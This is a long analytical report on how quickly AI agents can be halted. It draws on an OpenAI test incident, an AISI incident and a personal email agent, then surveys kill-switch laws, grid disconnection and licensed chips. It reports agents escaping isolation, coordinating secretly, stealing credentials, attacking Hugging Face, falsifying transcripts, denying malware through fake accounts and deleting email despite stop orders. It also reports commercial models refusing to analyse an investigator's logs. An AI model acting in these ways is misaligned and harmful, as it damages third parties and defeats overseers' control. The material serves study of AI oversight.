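All three withdrawals worked because the weights stayed on servers that the developer or its partners controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the model, because downloaded copies don't need the developer's servers or permission. ModemGuides' *Anthropic Fable 5 Suspended* presents this as an advantage for users, because they can't lose such a model overnight.

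The developer can take down its own download page, but this protects only people who have not yet downloaded the file, as when CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update. In April 2024, a Microsoft team released the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then deleted them about a day later after realising that it had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then other people had copies and were uploading them elsewhere, the news site 404 Media reported.

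The time a developer needs to withdraw an open-weight model from all its users has no upper limit. Each operator can halt its own copy, and a cloud company can stop every copy it hosts, but neither can stop a copy on someone else's private machine. Nobody has a list of the copies, so nobody could confirm that the last one had stopped.

This also limited what the June order could achieve. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sy pointed out in the PBS interview that some of the models that could match Fable on this task were open. Withdrawing Fable therefore took a strong general model away from its users, but anyone who had already downloaded one of the open models still had the ability that had alarmed officials. The order also would not have stopped a thief who had copied Fable's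 weights from running the model.

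## How long has it taken to stop AI agents that went out of bounds?

Anthropic could take an evening to withdraw Fable because nobody had reported any harm from it. A month later, OpenAI had to stop agents that had already broken into another company. It first tried to stop them five and a half hours after the alert that led to its response. When that alert came, agents had been reaching the internet without permission for eleven and a half days.

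These agents were part of an internal OpenAI evaluation, not a public product. The evaluation used ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, both without the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of them cooperated through an improvised message board, got online and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives many of the times to the minute, in UTC, so this is probably the best-documented halt of misbehaving AI agents so far.

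### Two warnings before the attack

On 26 June, agents in the evaluation gained administrator access to an internal service that supplied them with software packages. A security monitor raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

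OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The reason may be that an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so signs of hacking look normal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a month earlier, another team had seen an agent use a message board and agents reach the internet. OpenAI admits that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or see why it mattered.

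The agents carried on for another week, until their activity knocked out the package service late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found signs that somebody had taken over the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the outside internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

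OpenAI had already interrupted the agents once. It closed the routes they had been using, but restarted the evaluation before it understood why they kept looking for ways out. The same research model, running the same kind of test, soon found another route.

### Eleven days without an effective alert

The number of agents involved grew quickly after that. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, traces the growth through the agents' messages. (Both organisations study the risks of advanced AI.) One agent set up a new message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. An alert on the first evening would have come when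 a few dozen agents were involved and before they had attacked the company.

Agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack after two to three days by cutting off their access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with finding the intrusion, but doesn't give the times needed to work out how long detection and response each took. Most of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

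Part of the attack had already ended by then. METR found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, and nobody has explained why. If they hit a preset limit, that limit slowed the attack more than any human decision had up to that point.

Hugging Face could stop the attack only on its own systems. Other agents kept running at OpenAI, and the message board has entries up to 19 July. Hugging Face could not ask anybody to shut the agents down because it did not know whose they were.

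OpenAI also didn't know at first that it was the source of the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again, about stolen credentials it had found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI realised that it was the source, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a week had passed since the breach.

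### From the alert to the stop

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It was for unusual activity by the internal package service's accounts, and nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. The agents kept working while OpenAI investigated.

| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | – | A security monitor raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
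| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | An agent completes its test challenge |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 00:55, 20 July | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete the administrator account |

All the agent actions OpenAI lists for that day came more than two and a half hours after the alert. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents tried to blind the tool, but the slow decision gave them time to obtain credentials that might have helped them do so.

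OpenAI has not published when a responder first read the alert, how long the investigation took or when somebody gave the order to stop. The alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on weekends. The timing may explain some of the delay, although OpenAI could have had responders awake in other time zones.

It is also unclear when the last agent stopped acting. OpenAI's timeline contains no agent action after 17:34, but it lists only key events and does not give the time the last run ended. A run could also have effects after it ended. According to METR, some agents had set up automatic "trip-wires" earlier in July that sent information to the message board after the agent was no longer running.

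Ending every run would not have been enough by itself, because agents also left behind things that other agents could use. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found a key from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

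### Ten more days to find every copy

By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked all new launches of ExploitGym. This stopped the test, but related versions of the model were still running elsewhere in the company. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the model family by 23 July, and it also locked down the weights.

On 25 July, two days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and other models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop by then. On 29 July it identified one more checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training, that was still handling a small amount of traffic, and shut it down that day.

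This checkpoint is a clear example of a straggler. It was a copy of a model that had helped to attack another company, and it stayed available for six days after the reported shutdown. The lack of traffic probably made it harder to notice. OpenAI reports no harm from it.

The four stages, counted from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, look like this:

| Stage | Start and end | Length |
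|---|---|---|
| Detection | Renewed internet access to the alert of 19 July | 11 days 12 h |
| Decision | The alert to the first attempt to stop the runs | At most 5 h 34 min |
| Propagation | That attempt to the shutdown of the last known checkpoint | About 10 days |
| Drain | The last shutdown to the last effect | Not published |

The ten days of propagation probably include a second decision. On 19 July, responders set out to stop one evaluation, ExploitGym. OpenAI later widened the stop to the whole model family, but has not published when. Propagation ended much sooner if we count only the ExploitGym evaluation, though OpenAI gives no exact time for that.

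Detection took the longest, and that delay mattered most to Hugging Face. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place before the alert of 19 July, so an instant decision that day would have protected OpenAI's own secrets but would not have spared Hugging Face any harm.

The first episode, in June, was a different kind of failure because the longest stage was deciding what to do. Within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access, an alert reached people who could act, and they understood roughly what was happening. OpenAI took the package service offline eight days after the alert, a delay that better monitoring alone would not have shortened.

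### What investigators could establish afterwards

No independent party has fully checked OpenAI's account of its response. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, but their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI also limited their review to events up to 13 July. They could confirm from the agents' transcripts that Hugging Face's cut-off that day worked, but they did not examine the alert of 19 July or anything OpenAI did after it.

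Their work does show how hard it is to verify a halt on this scale. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Each transcript had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers reconstructed those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. They used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and it made errors that they took a while to notice.

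In at least 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also replaced the record of what a tool did with something else. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique and no sign that an agent had used it to hide anything important, but it could not rule out subtler changes. An operator that uses an agent's own transcript to work out when the agent last acted could therefore get the wrong time.

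Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to sort through more than 17,000 logged events, but the models refused because their safeguards did not distinguish between an investigator's attack logs and an actual attack. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and finished the work in hours. It says this would usually take days, and it now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

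### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has since expanded its use of monitors that read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and has set times for what should happen when they find something:

- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity comes to light. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.
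- If the teams cannot show conclusively within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- If nobody answers, software will end the evaluation automatically. OpenAI is still building this and has said only that it will act after "a short period of time".

In June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, whoever wants a run to continue must justify continuing it. The responders of 27 June had confirmed that the agents were misusing the package service, so they could hardly have called the alert false, and the rule would have required a pause. But a responder could still judge real activity harmless and treat the alert as a false alarm. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, which should make this harder. The list will include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised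 coordination between agents, both of which the responders saw in June.

On 19 July, the rule would have called for a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first extracted data early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July, at least nine days before the real alert. If responders had then followed the 30-minute rule and the pause had worked, the breach probably would not have happened.

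This estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made it about activity it had already studied, and has not published the new monitors' false alarm rate. That rate matters because people who are paged ten times a night will stop taking the alerts seriously, so a monitor may fail even if it catches everything.

The targets also leave out two parts of the stop time. The first 30 minutes begin when a monitor flags the activity, which may be well after the activity starts. OpenAI has also set no limit on how long a pause may take to reach every run. It is developing tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or test, which should help pauses take effect faster. The checkpoint it found on 29 July would be a good test case for these tools.

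### One hour at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to stop its own agents the same month. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team running the test began checking within minutes. The team found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines within one hour of the alert.

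That hour covers the decision and the technical work of ending the runs. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, so detection took much longer. AISI later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards, and it did not monitor the runs as they happened. It is now adding monitoring that can block an action in progress.

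The technical report's timeline of the most serious run, which Willison (2026) reproduces, covers 34.5 hours. During that time, a stranger warned publicly that the proposed code contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second fake account to back up its denial. Because the agent had been posing as an ordinary programmer, the stranger had no obvious way of knowing whom to contact. AISI credits its own monitoring with the discovery, not this warning.

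Several things probably made AISI's response quicker than OpenAI's. AISI had 122 runs to end, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI got its alert on a Tuesday morning, and a malicious proposal to a real project left little doubt that something was wrong. Both organisations were running tests and had no customers to cut off, so the consequences of stopping don't explain the difference.

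The hour does not cover everything the agents had started. They had sent messages with harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI tools to find and carry out, and any of these could have taken effect after the runs ended. Later agents in the same test also found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI worked with GitHub, the site where much of this happened, to remove the leftovers, but its account doesn't give the date they finished. AISI has found no real-world harm.

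### A personal agent that kept deleting

The owner of a personal agent has no security team, but may be watching when something goes wrong. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. The agent ran on a Mac mini desktop computer, and she was talking to it from her phone when it began deleting emails.

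Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of a user's timestamped messages to an AI agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capital letters. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out her old mail. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she ran to the computer to end it there.

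Nobody has published when the OpenClaw agent first deleted one of the Meta AI director's emails or when she reached the machine, so the total time it took to stop the agent is unknown. It was still going more than a minute after she first told it not to continue. The number of emails deleted is also uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, puts it in the hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

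Yue quickly noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent. The delay came in propagating her order to stop, because her messages went to the model as part of the conversation and did not directly affect the program carrying out the deletions. The screenshot does not show whether the model ignored the messages or had not yet received them. A stop button in the program would not have depended on the model receiving or obeying her messages, although some agent software lets an action finish even after a user cancels the run.

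Her instruction to wait for approval had the same weakness. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost the instruction. An operator could avoid this by letting the agent read mail but not delete it, because permissions set in the email account still apply when an instruction is lost.

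In principle, this was one of the easiest systems to halt, because it was one agent on one machine in a known place. But the only control that worked was on that machine, and Yue was somewhere else. She might have done better to use her phone to revoke the agent's access to her email, though a revoked credential can keep working for several minutes.

| Case | Before the alert | From the alert to the stop | Times not published |
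|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 8 July | 11 days 12 h | 5 h 34 min until responders began; about 10 days until the last known checkpoint | The order to stop, the end of the last run |
| Hugging Face's defence | Within a total of 2–3 days | Within the same total | All clock times for detection and response |
| AISI | Up to about 3½ days | Under 1 h to end all runs | The removal of leftover accounts and files |
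| Yue's personal agent | Not published | More than 2 min after her first message | The first deletion, the final stop |

OpenAI and AISI both took far longer to notice the misbehaviour than to begin stopping it. They were running large numbers of agents for days at a time, and nobody was reading the output as it appeared. Yue was watching the agent work but had no working control within reach. A company that runs agents unattended overnight would probably gain most from better monitoring, while someone using an agent at a desk may need only a reliable stop button.

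Four cases are too few to say what is typical, and organisations choose which incidents to disclose. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing, but it does not report how long either company took to stop them.

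## Could a government order or a power cut work faster?

In all four cases, the people running the agents or defending against them ended the episode without an order from any public authority. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe want companies to have a shutdown switch ready, and some also want officials to be able to order its use. An order will usually come later than the company could have acted on its own, because somebody first has to notice the problem, tell the government and persuade an official. An order can save time when the company can't or won't stop the system, or when several companies have to act at once.

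### What the rules ask for

A rule on stopping an automated system can set a maximum time, require a test, or require only that the system can be stopped. The rules and proposals on AI are looser than Europe's trading rules, which set a five-second limit for alerts and require a yearly test of the kill function.

| Rule or proposal | Time limit for the halt | Test of the switch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
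| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | None | None beforehand, but an audit after each order | In committee in late November 2026 |
| California's executive order of 18 September 2026 | None yet | None yet | Experts are advising the state |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | None | None in the article | Adopted in 2024, with a later start date |
| United Kingdom | None | None | The government rejected a kill switch |

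H.R. 9917, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop inference (the computing that produces a model's output), cut off all users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill itself requires no drill, so a company might comply without ever having tested these abilities.

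If DHS orders a halt, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order. It must do these things "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no deadline for the halt itself. The shortest deadline in the bill is the 48 hours a company has to ask DHS to reconsider. Fines for violating the emergency provisions can reach $20 million a day, so a company that took four hours to obey and one that took twenty would face the same maximum if DHS judged both too slow. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, which could excuse a company whose switch fails the first time DHS orders its use.

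Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, DHS must publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, and those could still include a target time.

The bill's chances have improved since July. On 18 November House Democrats elected Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, to their fourth-ranking post, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

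Feldgoise and colleagues list two other proposals to require kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Tom Kean. They describe the proposed switches as able to "rapidly interrupt" an AI system, but give no figure for how rapidly.

Governor Gavin Newsom's order revives part of a California bill he vetoed in 2024, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The order tells the state to advance the creation of a "potential" switch. On 23 September Newsom named four experts to advise on it, and *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes a requirement for companies to build one as a proposal under consideration. A federal law could also limit what California may require. Broadband Breakfast reports that the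 FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding new duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting if passed as introduced. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

The EU's stop provision is already part of an adopted law, but it applies to AI systems for uses that the law classes as high-risk, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and does not automatically cover a general-purpose agent. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". This resembles a controlled, category 1 stop in a factory. Perez objects that the provision leaves hard questions open, including who may press the button, what counts as a safe state and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the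 starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, so companies should check the latest consolidated text before relying on either date.

Britain's government turned down calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The remark quoted in the headline is about superintelligences "created in the US", and a British switch would have limited power over those. A British law could make a company stop serving British users, but it could not by itself switch off a model in an American data centre.

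Perez found similar gaps across all forty laws, standards and policies he surveyed. Only seven contain binding duties to stop a system, and none fully specifies how several owners should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep or when the system may run again.

### How long an order would take to arrive

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. DHS must then consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred before it can order a halt.

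OpenAI's July incident shows how slow this could be. If the bill had been law and had covered the company's internal tests, the alert that OpenAI's monitor raised about the agents on 27 June would have made a report due by 12 July, the day after the agents began extracting data from Hugging Face. Counting from the 19 July alert, the deadline would have been 3 August, five days after OpenAI found and shut down the last known copy of the model. A worried company could report within the hour, but it would probably also stop the system itself.

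The bill would probably not have covered that incident anyway. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and that exemption could still apply.

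A new model may also fall outside the bill. A covered company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and the computing used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million. If each model counts as a separate technology, Claude Fable 5 would not have qualified in June 2026, because it was three days old and had earned nothing the year before. If the phrase covers all of a company's AI systems together, a large developer's new models would qualify from their first day. DHS would have to update the definitions every year and could clarify which reading applies.

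The list of covered incidents is otherwise broad. DHS could act if a system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage, or if a system interfered with a shutdown, hid an action from a monitor or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. However, DHS could issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred, not in response to a credible risk of one. For that situation, the bill asks DHS to consider requiring companies to have graduated measures ready.

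### The case for a public switch, and the case against

Lieu, quoted in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, argues that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Authority matters most when the company has a reason to refuse. Stopping a popular model costs its developer money, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people. An official could also order a developer, a cloud company and a bank to act at once, which no customer or victim can do.

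A law might also make such orders fairer. The government relied on export controls in June, and Perez notes that it has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order on advanced AI issued a week earlier did not specify who may halt a deployment. Anthropic objected to the directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

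The AI Kill Switch Act meets some of those conditions. The action DHS orders must be proportionate, DHS must report to Congress, and the company can go to a federal appeals court. But a mistaken order would stay in force while DHS reconsidered it. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and DHS has five days to answer, so a week could pass before DHS had to respond, and its silence would count as a refusal. Keeping the order in force makes sense if the system is dangerous. If the order is a mistake, or an official is using it to punish the company, customers could lose a week of work.

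Klaassen and Frazier think it is dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Their worry has some merit because the bill's list of incidents is broad. Current agents quite often pursue goals their operators did not intend, so an official looking for a reason to act against a particular company might find one.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses what happens to businesses that rely on a model when DHS orders it to stop. Under the bill, DHS would weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the system. That would keep a hospital's software running, but it could also let a misbehaving agent continue. When Anthropic withdrew Fable, Notion's agents continued on an older model with the same credentials and instructions.

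The most hostile view comes from a Washington Examiner commentary, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The title overstates the danger, but a switch that can stop every copy of a widely used model is a target for anyone who wants to disrupt the organisations that depend on it. Companies' private switches carry this risk as well as public ones, so it is a reason to protect the switch rather than have none.

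Perez uses an escalator to show two ways the power to stop a machine can fail. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. An employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. Anyone can also stop an escalator without cause, and a sudden stop can injure riders. Giving more people the power to halt an AI system may shorten the wait for somebody to act, but it doesn't ensure that any of them will act in time, and it increases the number of people who can halt the system by mistake.

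The power to order a shutdown is therefore useful when a company refuses to stop, but it is a poor way to make a shutdown faster. Axios reports that OpenAI's stated goal since its July incident is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If these work, they will finish long before an official could sign an order.

### Six rungs, with the power grid at the bottom

If a company can't stop its system and nobody else can stop it through software, officials might try to cut the electricity. Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, place this last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

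| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deploying firm | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | It has credentials nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
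| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data centre's landlord | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

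The paper describes a case that might call for an order to cut power. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody can list them all, and sends the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or its servers. By the time anybody notices, the first three rungs have failed.

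Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous scenario, because officials might disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened a whole country. In the moderate case, officials would have to follow the law, and US law gives neither federal nor state officials a fast way to cut the power. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court could order the disconnection, and according to the Brown paper, the courts are the most realistic route if private firms do not act. But getting the order could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

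How long an agent needs to copy itself elsewhere depends on how much data it has to move. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the agent can send data out at ten gigabits a second, the copy takes about 13 minutes. If the agent's program can use a model that is already running somewhere else, it need only copy itself and its notes, which might take seconds. Both estimates assume that the agent has somewhere to go and that nothing blocks the transfer. Under those conditions, a court would have to act extraordinarily quickly to stop even the 13-minute copy. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

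Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where developers train frontier models. In the paper's example, the agent's servers are in a shared data centre, so disconnecting the building would cut off every other tenant too. The paper also criticises current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act does this by leaving the method to later rules and to the companies.

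### What a power cut does inside the building

Grid electricity usually reaches a server through a bank of batteries. If the grid fails, the batteries take over without a noticeable break while diesel generators start, so the servers and any AI system on them keep running. On-site power kept data centres going this way in the two recent grid disconnections that Colgan and colleagues cite.

Data centres sometimes leave the grid at the government's request. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that the US Energy Department told sites on the East Coast to use their backup generators during a heatwave in July 2026, which freed grid power for air conditioning. The request made sense only because the sites could keep running without the grid.

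Suppose a site has five minutes of battery power and enough diesel for 48 hours. If the utility disconnects it and the backup systems work, the servers can run for about two days, or longer if more fuel is delivered. If the generators fail to start, as happened at a Google site in Britain in October, the servers stop after about five minutes. So officials who order a grid disconnection cannot know whether the halt will take minutes or days unless they can also stop the generators.

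An emergency power-off is a switch inside the building, meant mainly for fires and for people in danger of electric shock. It breaks the circuit between the batteries and the servers, so neither the batteries nor the generators can keep the servers running. It usually shuts off the room's cooling as well. The servers stop almost at once, which makes this a category 0 stop. They lose everything in their working memory, including the loaded model and any task in progress.

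The switch works quickly once somebody presses it, but first somebody has to reach the building or persuade its staff by phone, which may take much longer. Each switch usually covers only one room or part of a building, so a large site may have many.

Like any stop at one site, the switch does not stop copies running elsewhere, cancel actions that outside services have already accepted, or revoke credentials that another program can use. The weights and the agent's files also stay on the disks. If the operator has set the servers to restart when power returns, the agent may restart with them.

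Software like Meta's, which moves work out of a failed region, could restart the agent in another city. An operator should therefore disable this software for the agent before cutting the power, and keep the servers off the network when the power comes back.

A power cut is most useful for a system that runs in one known place, has no working copies elsewhere and no longer responds to its operator's commands. The owner of the building can then act faster than any court. For a service spread over several clouds, the operators would need to cut power in many buildings, and refusing requests in software would almost certainly be quicker.

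### Chips that need permission to run

A licensed chip, which runs on a lease, would avoid the need to reach every building, because the issuer could stop it by declining to renew. The Center for a New American Security's 2024 proposal for an "operating license" follows this idea. One possible design would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds two keys into the chip. One proves the chip's identity, and the other lets it recognise the issuer's signature.
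2. Before its licence runs out, the chip sends the issuer a request containing a new random number.
3. The issuer checks that the chip may continue and returns a signed licence with the chip's identity, the random number and an expiry time.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number, then continues until the new expiry time.
5. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down until it receives one.

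The random number prevents the chip's owner from reusing an old licence. The owner might also try to set the chip's clock back, so the chip needs a clock the owner can't change, or it could count its own processing cycles instead.

Once the issuer decides to stop renewing licences, all the chips will stop within one licence period, plus any clock error. In a large deployment, this will usually take nearly the full period. If licences last a day and each chip renews every hour, every chip will have between 23 and 24 hours left when the issuer decides. A one-minute licence would cut the wait to a minute, but a two-minute failure of the issuer's servers would then stop every chip, whereas chips with one-day licences could keep running through a failure of up to 23 hours.

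A licence also applies to a chip rather than to a model. To stop one misbehaving agent, the issuer would need to know which chips were running it, and perhaps only the data centre's operator could tell them. If the operator refused, the issuer could let every licence in the building expire, but that would stop the other tenants' work too. A register of chips and their locations would at least help officials find the hardware, which they might struggle to do today.

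This mechanism has to be in the chips before an emergency starts. Chips already in data centres would keep running without it unless somebody could add it through an update. If a law required it in every new chip from January 2028, and chips stayed in use for five years, the last chips without it would not retire until 2033. Until then, a dangerous system could run on older chips, and it would not need many of them.

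The chips would also have to withstand tampering by their owners, who can try to extract a chip's keys, replace its software or disable the part that checks the licence. A successful attack might affect only one chip, but a flaw shared by a whole production run could let owners bypass the licensing on every chip in it.

The issuer would be an even more attractive target. A thief who stole its signing key could issue licences to any chip that accepted that key, including those the government had ordered to stop. An attacker without the key could still stop every chip that depended on the issuer's servers by keeping those servers offline for longer than one licence period.

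## What do realistic stop times mean for how frontier AI is deployed?

A chip licence that lasts a day lets a system run for up to a day after the issuer decides to stop it. Whether that is too long depends on how much harm the system can do in a day. Engineers who build factory machines have long handled this kind of problem by measuring how long a machine takes to stop, then changing the design until it cannot hurt anyone in that time.

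### How stopping time fixes a machine's design

Many industrial presses sit behind a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the machine when a person breaks one. The curtain must be far enough from the moving parts for the machine to stop before the person reaches them. The international standard ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate this distance. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards*, from a sensor manufacturer, gives the traditional form of the rule:

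S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger. K is a person's approach speed, and T is the time from the curtain's response to a standstill. C allows for how far an arm can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects bodies rather than fingers, Keyence uses a K of 1,600 millimetres per second, which is walking speed, and a C of 850 millimetres, about the length of an arm.

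If T is 0.3 seconds, the curtain must be at least 1,330 millimetres away. If a worn brake raises T to 0.5 seconds, the minimum distance rises to 1,650 millimetres, so the factory has to repair the brake or move the curtain back by 32 centimetres. If there is no room to move it, the standard requires a change to the design. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that the 2024 edition replaces C with two more detailed allowances and that a factory measuring T must use the slowest of ten results. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA tells factories in its *Machine Guarding eTool* to measure the stopping time with a special device, which they can use again later to check that the distance is still long enough.

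Refineries and chemical plants work with a time limit instead of a distance. An automatic shutdown has to finish within the process safety time, which is the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing, according to EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*. A common rule of thumb is that the shutdown should take less than half that time, though Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls this somewhat arbitrary. The margin allows for valves that stick and sensors that slow down with age. A margin of half covers a response that gets 7% slower every year for ten years, but some equipment barely ages and needs a much smaller margin.

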